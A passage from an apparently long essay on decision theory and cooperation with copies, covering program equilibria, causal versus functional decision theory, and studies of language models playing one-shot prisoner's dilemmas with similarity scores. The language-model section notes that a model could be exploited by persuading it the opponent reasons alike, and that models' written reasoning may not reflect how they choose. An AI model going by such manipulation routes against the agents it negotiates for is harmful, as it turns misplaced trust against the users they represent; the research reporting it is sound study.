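Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do if k were enormous. None gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to run to the limit and end in defection. That happens if k is too small, but above some threshold both programs find a proof and cooperate.

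The result follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a statement p(k) depends on a number k, and the system can prove for every k that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) grows fast enough, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate.

The two programs can cooperate even if their limits and designs differ. Critch calls a program "fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. Proofs about longer programs are longer, so the permitted proof length must grow quickly enough with the length of the opponent's code. If it does, any two fair programs with large enough limits cooperate with each other.

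Simulation may be more practical than searching for proofs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a program that cooperates outright with probability 1 per cent and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the rest copy it. The program is slightly unsafe, because an unconditional defector exploits it in 1 per cent of games, but if you submit such a defector, you expect only $11,000 instead of $1,000,000.

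Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this type respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike. This makes the programs far less brittle than MIRROR.

### Seeing only how different the programs are

All these programs need the opponent's full code, which players rarely have. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies games in which each program sees only a number that measures how different the two programs are.

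In their main example, each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise. Each program's noise is independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap and the noise is never above 1, so both programs always cooperate. One player might lower their threshold to 0.9 in the hope of defecting occasionally.

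1. The gap is now 0.1.
2. Your program cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which has a probability of 80 per cent.
3. The other program cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, which has a probability of 90 per cent.
4. With the standard sums, you gain 20 per cent of $1,000 and lose 10 per cent of $1,000,000.
5. You therefore expect $900,200 instead of $1,000,000.

Your cooperation falls twice as fast as the other player's, because you have both lowered your threshold and increased the gap. Raising your threshold to 1.1 does not help either, because your program would still always cooperate, while the other would cooperate only 90 per cent of the time. Both players choosing a threshold of 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

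A player who lowers her threshold by a small amount Δ gains about 2Δ(T − R) from defecting more and loses about Δ(R − S) because the other program defects more. Full cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if R − S is at least twice T − R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, R − S is 3 and T − R is 2, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. A player who lowers her threshold to 0.75 raises her expected payoff from 3 to 3.125.

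More noise of the same kind does not prevent cooperation. If the noise can be anything from 0 to 2, both players can choose a threshold of 2. But if the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no equilibrium guarantees cooperation.

The players also have to settle on one of many equilibria. With the standard payoffs, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, so two players who both use a threshold of 0.3 cooperate only 30 per cent of the time. Two players whose thresholds are zero or lower always defect, and neither can gain by changing alone.

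With the right measure of difference, players can reach every cooperative outcome that full access to the code allows, including very unequal ones. More natural measures rule out some of these unequal outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if one equilibrium is best for both players, it gives them equal payoffs. These conditions include a requirement that a program never counts as more different from its own copy than from another program, and a requirement that each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. The standard payoffs meet the second requirement, because defecting always earns you $1,000 and cooperating always gives the other player $1 million.

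In a further experiment, neural networks played a more complicated game, in which players can cooperate to different degrees. The payoff was −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. When two networks took turns learning to do best against each other, they generally ended up defecting, so ordinary training can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. In a second set of runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and against random opponents. After this, 26 of 28 pairs learned to cooperate partially, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.8.

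### A puzzle with three players

Agents of the timeless family can do badly against simpler agents in a three-player game, even if they can read everyone's code. In a puzzle posted on LessWrong in 2011, a very large population consists of TDT agents and unconditional defectors. Someone repeatedly picks three agents at random and shows each the others' code. An agent who cooperates gives three children to each of the other two, and an agent who defects gives herself two children. Children reason as their parents did, and each agent wants only to maximize the number of her own children.

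*Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key* calculates a TDT agent's choice by assuming that any other TDT agent in the group will make the same choice.

| The other two players | Her children if she cooperates | Her children if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 0 | 2 |
| One TDT agent and one defector | 3 | 2 |
| Two TDT agents | 6 | 2 |

She therefore cooperates whenever at least one of the others is a TDT agent. A defector who meets two TDT agents receives three children from each and gives herself two, for a total of eight. If the population starts with equal numbers of each type, both types average 3.5 children, so their proportions stay the same. If everyone were a TDT agent, each would have six children.

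The TDT agents do even worse if the population includes agents who cooperate only when both other players are of their own kind. These selective agents eventually displace everyone else, whatever the starting proportions, even though they are little more than a three-player version of MIRROR.

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, by the puzzle's author, attributes the result to each agent wanting children while the puzzle measures her success by her descendants many generations later. If she cared about distant descendants too, she would usually cooperate only with two other TDT agents. She would have fewer children in some groups, but agents like her would crowd out the defectors and have at least a fair chance against the clique. If the prizes were money instead of children, there would be no puzzle, since she would rightly take $3 over $2 and not mind that a defector got $8.

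A commenter on the answer key thinks short-sightedness is only part of the mismatch. In the puzzle, a type's success depends on its share of the population, and a type can have more descendants and still end up in the minority. An agent meant to win by that standard should want a larger share.

Another commenter finds a mistake in the table. If TDT agents refuse to help defectors, later TDT agents will meet fewer defectors. An agent who does not know when her turn will come should therefore consider how her policy affects the groups she is likely to face, even if she wants only children of her own. The author accepts that the simple calculation is not enough. This objection seems to me the more serious one, because it applies without changing what the agents want.

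### Why a causal agent can submit these programs

A causal agent can submit a program that cooperates, because the other program reads her code before it acts. Suppose she thinks the other player will submit MIRROR with probability r and an unconditional defector otherwise. She expects $1,000 from submitting an unconditional defector and $1,000 + $999,000 × r from submitting MIRROR. She loses nothing by submitting MIRROR even if he submits an unconditional cooperator, since MIRROR defects against it. She would prefer the unconditional defector only if she had reason to expect something like TrollBot.

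The players can also make r large by promising each other to submit the same text. In the ordinary game, a player who has promised to cooperate still gains by defecting. Here, if each expects the other to keep the promise, neither has a reason to submit anything else. CDT does not require them to reach this agreement, and if each expects the other to submit a defector, neither can gain by submitting MIRROR alone.

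Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this approach "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". Only the people who submit the programs need to be rational. MIRROR does not calculate what would happen if it defected, and FairBot does not compare payoffs. Their cooperation is therefore not evidence that an agent that did compare payoffs would cooperate.

By contrast, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which also studies how language models respond to similarity scores, includes the agent's own reasoning in its definition of equilibrium. An agent who considers changing her strategy treats this as evidence that similar agents will change theirs. If the similarity is zero, this gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, while exact copies must play whichever shared strategy is best for them all. But a causal agent would not accept this evidence as a reason to cooperate.

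Critch argues that his result directly challenges CDT. He imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their choices at the same time. Neither printout affects the other, so a causal agent may think that one should print "defect" and collect the larger payoff. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

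This is close to the case of two sealed-off copies, but the unequal outcome is impossible for a different reason. A program that would print "defect" would have different code, and the FairBot in the other room would have read that code and defected. A causal theorist can accept this explanation, since the code affects both printouts. Exact copies can't produce the unequal outcome because they reason identically, whether or not either has read anything about the other. In that case, the causal theorist can still reply that a copy's act has no effect in the other room.

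Even if copies who know they are copies have in effect read each other's code, a causal agent's decision depends on when she could have changed what the other player knows. Suppose an engineer writes one program today, and tomorrow two copies of it play in sealed rooms, with the engineer receiving the first copy's winnings. Under CDT she should make the program cooperate, because her choice today causes both acts, and she gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. But if the program is itself a causal agent and each copy wants its own winnings, the copy in the first room will conclude that it should defect.

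## Whether earning more shows that cooperating is rational

Copies who cooperate with each other end up far richer than copies who defect. Many people take this as evidence that cooperating is rational, since a theory that makes a player poorer seems a bad guide for someone who wants money.

1. Players who cooperate with exact copies earn $1,000,000, and players who defect earn $1,000.
2. Everyone can see this before the game starts.
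3. A theory that recommends defecting therefore recommends something that will foreseeably leave a player poorer.
4. If she wants only the highest payoff, the theory that leaves her richer is the better guide.
5. She should therefore cooperate.

Yudkowsky uses this kind of argument to look for the right decision theory. He suggests looking first at which agents end up with the most money, and only then deciding which choices are reasonable. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post that opposes this method, attributes it to him and to the philosopher David Gauthier.

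### Two ways to compare the players

Causal theorists reply that the cooperators and the defectors faced different opponents. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gives this answer on behalf of people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He argues that they never had a choice about the million, because it was not in the box when they chose, and that the riches were "reserved for the irrational". Similarly, whatever a player's copy did, defecting paid her $1,000 more than cooperating would have.

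James Joyce makes the same reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his example, Rachel takes the thousand dollars and Irene refuses it. Rachel can admit that she wishes the predictor had taken her for someone like Irene. She still thinks she was right to take the thousand, because otherwise she would have left with nothing.

Imperfect copies make it easier to see what the two sides are comparing. Suppose 1,000 cooperators and 1,000 defectors each play against a copy of themselves that makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time.

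| | Copy cooperated | Copy defected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 900 players get $1,000,000 | 100 players get $0 | $900,000 |
| Defectors | 100 players get $1,001,000 | 900 players get $1,000 | $101,000 |

On average, the cooperators earn $799,000 more. But the defectors earn $1,000 more among players whose copies cooperated, and also among players whose copies defected. Both sides can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which comparison should guide a player.

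Average results can mislead. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers because a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. People who judged by average results would therefore give up smoking without reducing their risk of cancer. An experimenter could expose the mistake by deciding at random who smokes. Both groups would then have the lesion equally often, and the smokers would enjoy themselves more.

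The same experiment gives no clear answer for copies. If the experimenter randomly assigned a theory to each pair, pairs who cooperated would earn $999,000 more per player than pairs who defected. If she changed the theory of only one member of each pair, that member would earn $1,000 more by defecting. Choosing the relevant experiment requires first deciding whether to hold the copy's choice fixed.

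In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He thinks this distinction gives causal theorists a good answer to the argument from success, and then constructs a new problem in which he thinks a similar argument succeeds against EDT. On this view, a cooperating copy is an opportunity that the defectors never had, though an unusual one, because whether a player has it depends on how she reasons.

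*Riches and Rationality* makes a similar point in a dialogue. Chloe, who took both boxes, complains that Erica's boxes held more money. She also reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. An evidential agent who sees a million dollars takes both boxes, just as a causal agent does, so a good predictor will usually leave her only the thousand. Evidential theorists who use the argument from success against causal decision theory therefore face the same argument when the boxes are transparent.

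Lewis nevertheless concluded that the dispute is a standoff. He considered whether a predictor could reward choices that EDT considers irrational by leaving a million for anyone she expects to make them. She could not do so if the players knew her policy. If EDT rejected taking both boxes, taking both would be strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT would recommend it after all. The same contradiction arises if EDT rejects taking one box. Evidential theorists can therefore consistently hold that rational people never expect to end up poorer than irrational ones, and causal theorists can consistently deny it. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from success does not resolve the debate over CDT.

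### What counts as a fair test

If a predictor can reward people for being irrational, their wealth does not show that they chose well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and illustrate it with "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make them rich and punish everyone else, but that would be no reason to choose alphabetically.

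Alphabetical theorists, who choose the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, also do well in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because "cooperate" comes before "defect". But if the options are called "confess" and "stay silent", as in the original story, two alphabetical theorists will both confess. One good result is weak evidence for a theory. The theory needs to do well across many problems, including ones where its followers have no special advantage.

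Yudkowsky and Soares call a decision problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and not on the decision procedure that produced it. Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever their reason. The twin game is also fair, since two copies get a million each if they both cooperate, even if they do so only because "cooperate" comes before "defect" alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which an agent with accurate beliefs would do better by following a rival to FDT.

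In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT's followers would do badly if the government tortured everyone who believed in FDT. A commenter replies that one can invent such a world for any theory, which is why people call these problems unfair.

But fairness is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Only behaviour matters in this game, yet Fiona always loses and a causal agent might win. They think one should compare her result with that of a causal agent who must act differently from a copy of himself. They do not know a general way to translate problems from one agent to another.

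Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the word "depends" also keeps the definition from being neutral. A player's payoff in the twin game depends on her copy's act as well as her own, and a causal theorist will say that she has no control over that act, which makes the game unfair on that reading. An evidential theorist could instead count every outcome for which the agent's act is evidence, and EDT would then often do better than FDT. Schwarz sees no neutral definition on which FDT always wins.

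He adds that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts her victims very well demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Among people who receive the demand, CDT agents do much better, because they pay and FDT agents refuse. But blackmailers expect FDT agents to refuse and seldom target them, so FDT does better if one also counts the demands its followers never receive.

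In the comments, Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often earn more on average across a population. He would rather compare how agents do in many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, but he says he cannot prove that his test is better.

William MacAskill gives a harsher example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. She is long dead, and nobody will predict your choices again. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes the left box, because if the agent's algorithm returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put the bomb there.

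Being someone who would take the left box saves you $100 in almost every case, so before the prediction it is the better disposition to have unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But once you can see the bomb, taking that box is fatal. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell people to take the better option when they are certain of the result of each.

This principle does not count against cooperating with a copy, because neither player knows what the other has done. An evidential agent takes the right box and still cooperates with her copy. The bomb case is therefore a problem for FDT in particular, and for anyone who concludes that an act is rational because people disposed to perform it usually do well.

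### Acts, dispositions and algorithms

MacAskill complains that it is unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess acts, agents or decision procedures, which can deserve different verdicts. For example, a chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she may play better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. In the twin game, a causal theorist can likewise give different verdicts on the act, the agent and the decision procedure.

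| What one judges | What pays more | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| A player's act, with her copy's choice held fixed | Defecting | $1,000 |
| A disposition that both copies share | Cooperating | $999,000 |
| An algorithm that someone will build into both copies | Cooperating | $999,000 |

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, and an agent may have one that nobody chose. Building an algorithm, however, is an act, and a causal decision theorist can count its effects. She can therefore agree that an engineer should build agents disposed to cooperate, and that an agent is lucky to have that disposition, while denying that a player should cooperate.

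Gauthier tried to show that when a disposition is useful, the acts it leads to are rational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what she expects to benefit her most, given what others will do. A constrained maximiser does her part in an arrangement that benefits everyone if she expects the others to do theirs, even when she could gain by defecting. She defects against people she expects to defect.

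Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in a population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakenly cooperates with a straightforward maximiser. Everyone defects otherwise. Constrained maximisers then do better if

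rp(R − P) > q[r(T − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)].

Constrained maximisers do better than a straightforward maximiser only if their gain from cooperating with one another exceeds her gain from exploiting them plus their loss from trusting her. Suppose p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than 2.5 times q with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but only more than about 1.002 times q with the standard sums.

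A causal agent has an ordinary reason to become a constrained maximiser if others can partly see her disposition, because they will then treat her better. Gauthier goes further and says that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when she would gain more by cheating.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* denies that earning more shows that cooperating is rational, because being irrational can sometimes be useful. A demon might torture everyone who reasons better than some low standard, or someone might reward you each time you sincerely believed the conclusion of a bad argument. You would then have good reason to become worse at reasoning, but the argument would still be bad. Similarly, a disposition to cooperate could be worth having even if each act of cooperation were irrational.

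The analogy is imperfect, because the demon punishes people for how they think, while copies get their million simply by both cooperating. The bomb case doesn't have this problem, because its predictor responds only to what it predicts people will do.

Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argues that you should keep an assurance if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never given it. You should not carry out a failed threat, because that would leave you worse off than if you had never made it. This test seems to support cooperating with a copy but not taking the box with the bomb. Two constrained maximisers who cooperate get $1,000,000 each instead of $1,000, so they have no reason to regret their disposition. Someone who takes the left box when she can see the bomb would have lost only $100 if she had not been disposed to take it. A causal theorist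 will still object that a player should compare cooperating with what she could get by defecting now, not with what she would have got with a different disposition.

### Before and after the copy exists

An agent who follows causal decision theory and can rewrite herself will sometimes make herself cooperate. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent who gets two chances to do so.

1. The agent may change her own program.
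2. Someone copies her.
3. Each copy may change its own program.
4. The copies play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

At the first step, any change she makes will carry over to the copy. Making herself cooperate therefore causes both players to cooperate, and she expects $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. At the third step, neither copy can affect the other, so each expects to lose $1,000 by making itself cooperate, and both defect. The agent wants the same money throughout, but the effects of her choice change.

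Yudkowsky uses a similar test to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A causal agent would bind herself to take one box before the predictor examined her, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that would do nothing to prevent cancer. Taking one box is therefore a useful policy even by causal standards, unlike quitting.

A causal agent who rewrites herself today adopts a rule that takes account of links between her choices and any copies or predictions of her made from now on, but ignores links to those that already exist. Unlike FDT, this rule could lead her to cooperate with a copy made tomorrow and defect against one made yesterday, although both reason exactly as she does.

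This leaves her vulnerable to anyone who has her old code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who has copied an artificial agent's original program. He can release a virus that will cost the agent and himself $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he has copied the program but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can modify itself so that it will refuse to pay.

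A causal agent does not take this chance, because it treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, and once the virus is out, paying costs $50 million less than refusing. If it is certain that the researcher will predict payment, it would even spend $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. The researcher can work this out from the agent's old code, so he releases the virus and collects the payment.

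A causal theorist can accept this result without contradiction, since it is often too late to do what would have been useful earlier. But the result undermines the suggestion that one could safely build a causal agent and leave it to repair itself, because the repairs would never cover copies or predictions based on the agent's earlier code.

Defenders of cooperation can accept defection when the decision changes only one copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* agrees that an outside engineer who can reprogram one copy while the other stays as it is should make that copy defect. Her decision is not an output of the algorithm the copies share, so the other copy will not change with it.

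### Simulations and selection

Topper tried to settle the question by letting agents compete in a simulation. The population of 10,000 consists of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stand in for causal agents. In each generation, the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1 per cent of them and removes 1 per cent, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1 per cent a new type at random.

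In the first generation, FDT agents expect an average of 6.8 a game, causal agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents go on to dominate the population, but Topper finds that they do so only if the signal is at least about 65 per cent accurate. The threshold follows from his formulas. If the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, an FDT agent who sees the signal for her own type expects about 4.07 from cooperating and 4 from defecting when the signal is 65 per cent accurate. At 60 per cent she expects only 3.7 from cooperating, so FDT agents defect against everyone and do no better than causal agents.

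Much of this result follows from the set-up. Topper gives the causal agents no way to commit themselves or to change what others see, so they can only defect. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents who see the same signal will choose as they do, which is true because they all run the same code. An agent with no decision theory who followed the rule "cooperate if you see the FDT signal" would earn exactly as much as the FDT agents. A defector who gave off the FDT signal would earn more, averaging 7.8 in the first generation if such defectors were rare. The simulation therefore shows the value of recognising other cooperators but does not test the reasoning that leads FDT agents to cooperate.

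The outcome also depends on mutation. In one run, causal agents initially outnumbered FDT agents by about nine to one, but FDT agents still took over within 1,500 generations. Topper says that the FDT agents began cooperating with one another only when the two groups were about equal, and that without mutation the ratio stayed near nine to one. The program gives ten agents a random type in each generation, which would turn about 5,000 agents into FDT agents over the run.

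Topper also ran the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. An FDT agent expects 9,910 and a causal agent 1,100, so FDT agents quickly take over. This confirms that FDT agents earn more in this problem, which causal theorists never disputed.

In Topper's last game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A third of them guess at random from 0 to 100, a third are causal agents and a third follow FDT. The causal agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average. But Topper programmed the causal agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, and he admits that this makes them rather shallow. A causal agent can predict other causal agents without thinking that she controls them. If the causal agents predicted one another here, everyone not guessing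 at random would guess 20, and both theories would do equally well.

Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023, already circulating in 2013) compares causal, evidential and timeless decision theory (TDT) by calculation rather than simulation. Using TDT's diagrams, Altair finds that a TDT agent cooperates with an opponent who certainly uses TDT too, and defects against one whose reasoning is unrelated to hers.

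Altair concludes that TDT "consistently wins" on such problems. He defines a correct result as one that maximises expected utility, and says people judge this partly by intuition. But the theories disagree about how to calculate expected utility, so a causal theorist can reject his conclusion without finding a mistake in the mathematics. The comparison shows only what TDT recommends once someone has drawn the arrows in its diagrams.

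Competition may not favour agents who reason as FDT agents do, even if cooperators tend to prosper. A causal agent who expects to meet future copies of herself, or opponents who can read her code, can commit in advance to cooperating and earn the same million. An FDT agent's remaining advantage is that she can cooperate without having prepared for the game. She benefits from this only if the other agent's choice varies with hers, which it may not do even if both accept the same theory, since they may still apply it differently.

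Agents can also cooperate because they care about each other. Schwarz says that to succeed in a world like ours, he would build an agent who follows causal decision theory and cares about other people. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. Evolution might also have produced cooperation by changing what people want, without changing how they choose.

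Some kinds of learning even favour defection. Suppose a program learns by trying each act and recording what it earns, while its opponent learns to predict it. As long as the program usually cooperates, the opponent predicts cooperation and cooperates too. When the program occasionally defects at random, the opponent cannot foresee it, so the program earns $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 and learns to defect more often. The opponent then learns to predict defection, and eventually both defect and get $1,000 each. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a common family of learning algorithms can settle only on policies that are best when others' predictions of those policies are held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes.

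If the program were paired with an exact copy that also shared its random numbers, it would learn to cooperate rather than defect, because each time it tried defecting it would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

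## What language models do when they meet similar players

People increasingly use language models, programs trained to predict text, as agents that buy, bid and negotiate for them. Two of these agents may well run the same model, since many users choose from the few most capable ones. An agent could therefore routinely meet a copy of itself, which almost no human player ever does.

Most such pairs are imperfect copies. As *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* points out, an exact match would also require the same instructions, surrounding software and quantisation (the numerical precision at which the model runs). Even then, models usually pick their words partly at random. If two runs each cooperate 70 per cent of the time and their random draws are independent, they make the same choice 58 per cent of the time.

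Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas when nobody mentions similarity, whether or not they reason before answering. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that cooperation rates across 38 games ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Those trials average about 16 decisions each, so many probably involved repeated play, which gives even a causal agent reasons to cooperate.

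### Nine models and a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent. They described the score as a measure of how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and said that the other agent could see it too. They collected ten answers from each model at each score.

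| Model | No mention of similarity | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defect | Move from full defection at 0% to full cooperation, which they reach at 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates most at 80%, in 70% of cases, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Randomises | Cooperates slightly more often |

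Ten answers is a small sample, but Claude's fall from 70 per cent to zero is too large to attribute to chance. In one answer at a score of 100 per cent, Claude argued that both players reason identically, so both will see that defecting is dominant and will defect. A causal theorist makes the same reply to Hofstadter's argument for superrationality. GPT-5.4 mini argued similarly at the same score.

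The models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to decide what the other player would do the rest of the time. Most assumed that it would choose independently and defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. At a score of 70 per cent, these assumptions lead to different choices:

| If the other player does not match, it | Cooperate | Defect |
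|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Does the opposite | 1.4 | 1.6 |

On the first assumption, cooperating is better above a score of 50 per cent. On the second, the score is the matching probability, and the threshold for these payoffs is 75 per cent. The models may therefore have switched at different scores partly because they interpreted the scores differently.

The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different", so that 90 per cent similar became 10 per cent different. Gemma then cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude never cooperated. Gemini's behaviour hardly changed. In another test, they told the models that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen still cooperated some of the time, although they had no number to use in a calculation.

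### The reasons models gave

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each player's written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was a prominent justification for every model at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers. Concern for the players' combined payoff stayed mostly absent.

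This fits the by-product view, on which players cooperate with copies only because they expect to gain. But the prompt had told the models to maximise their own points, so they were unlikely to write much about anyone else's. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its choice. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) cites research showing that such reasoning is an unreliable guide to a model's behaviour.

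In a 2026 study, Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, rather than on whether the players were the same model. Ines, who cooperates only for her own gain, would behave this way. A more direct test would be to tell a model that it faces an exact copy whose switch has jammed at "cooperate". The model would defect if it reasoned like Ines and cooperate if it reasoned like Tom.

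### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models account for this by telling them where the score came from. They attributed some scores to questions about decision theory or moral dilemmas, others to a personality test or a survey of everyday interests, and two to coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either player.

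The source of the score made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when a random score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to random scores much as they did to other scores. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

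They then calculated real scores for pairs of models and had the pairs play. Two defectors get 1 each, and two cooperators get 2 each. When the score was the rate at which two models gave the same answers to moral questions, players averaged 1.73. When the score came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models often gave different answers, they averaged 1.02.

But the average rose to 1.62 when each model instead judged its own similarity from the other's answers and explanations on that same exam. The models cooperated more because they rated themselves as much more similar than their answers indicated, not because they had become more alike. This earned them more points, but it also means someone could exploit a model by persuading it that they think alike.

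### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium for players who reason in this way. Suppose both players use the strategy s, which may involve randomising, and you consider switching to another strategy, s′. Let b be the probability that the other player switches with you. Otherwise, she keeps to s. The pair is a similarity equilibrium if, for every s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s),

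where u is your expected payoff, with your strategy written first and the other player's second. Setting b to 0 gives a Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives the case of exact copies.

To see whether mutual cooperation survives with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, first suppose that you can only switch outright to defecting. The other player defects with you with probability b and keeps cooperating otherwise, so you expect

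b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b.

If b is at least 1/2, this is no more than the 3 you get from mutual cooperation. In general, b must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same threshold as for the chance of another round in a repeated game.

Now suppose you can randomise. You defect with a small probability ε, so the other player defects with probability bε. The two draws are independent.

1. You defect alone with probability ε(1 − bε) and gain 2 compared with mutual cooperation.
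2. The other player defects alone with probability bε(1 − ε), and you lose 3.
3. You both defect with probability bε², and you lose 2.
4. Your expected gain is therefore ε(2 − 3b − bε).

For a very small ε, this is positive whenever b is below 2/3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if b is at least 2/3.

For example, if b is 0.6, you expect only 2.6 if you always defect. But if you defect 10 per cent of the time, the other player defects 6 per cent of the time, and you expect 3.014. Occasional defection does better because the two players rarely defect at the same time. If a player who switched with you also shared your random draws, this advantage would disappear, and a similarity of 1/2 would be enough for cooperation.

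Mutual defection is an equilibrium for these payoffs only if b is at most 1/4. When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is two-thirds when b is 1/2.

Randomising does not change the threshold in the game the models played, because T + S equals R + P. The threshold is 1/2 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 0.001 with the standard sums.

The equilibrium predicts some of the models' behaviour well. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation, which lowered the predicted threshold from 50 per cent to 20 per cent in one version and 10 per cent in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost all the time once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. When Gemini reasoned for longer, it switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating, as the equilibrium predicts.

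The prediction is less accurate with three players. In a game where each contribution takes one point from the contributor and gives all three players half a point, the predicted threshold is again 50 per cent. Gemini contributed at high rates once the score reached 60 per cent, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude did not contribute at all.

### Agents that predict their own acts

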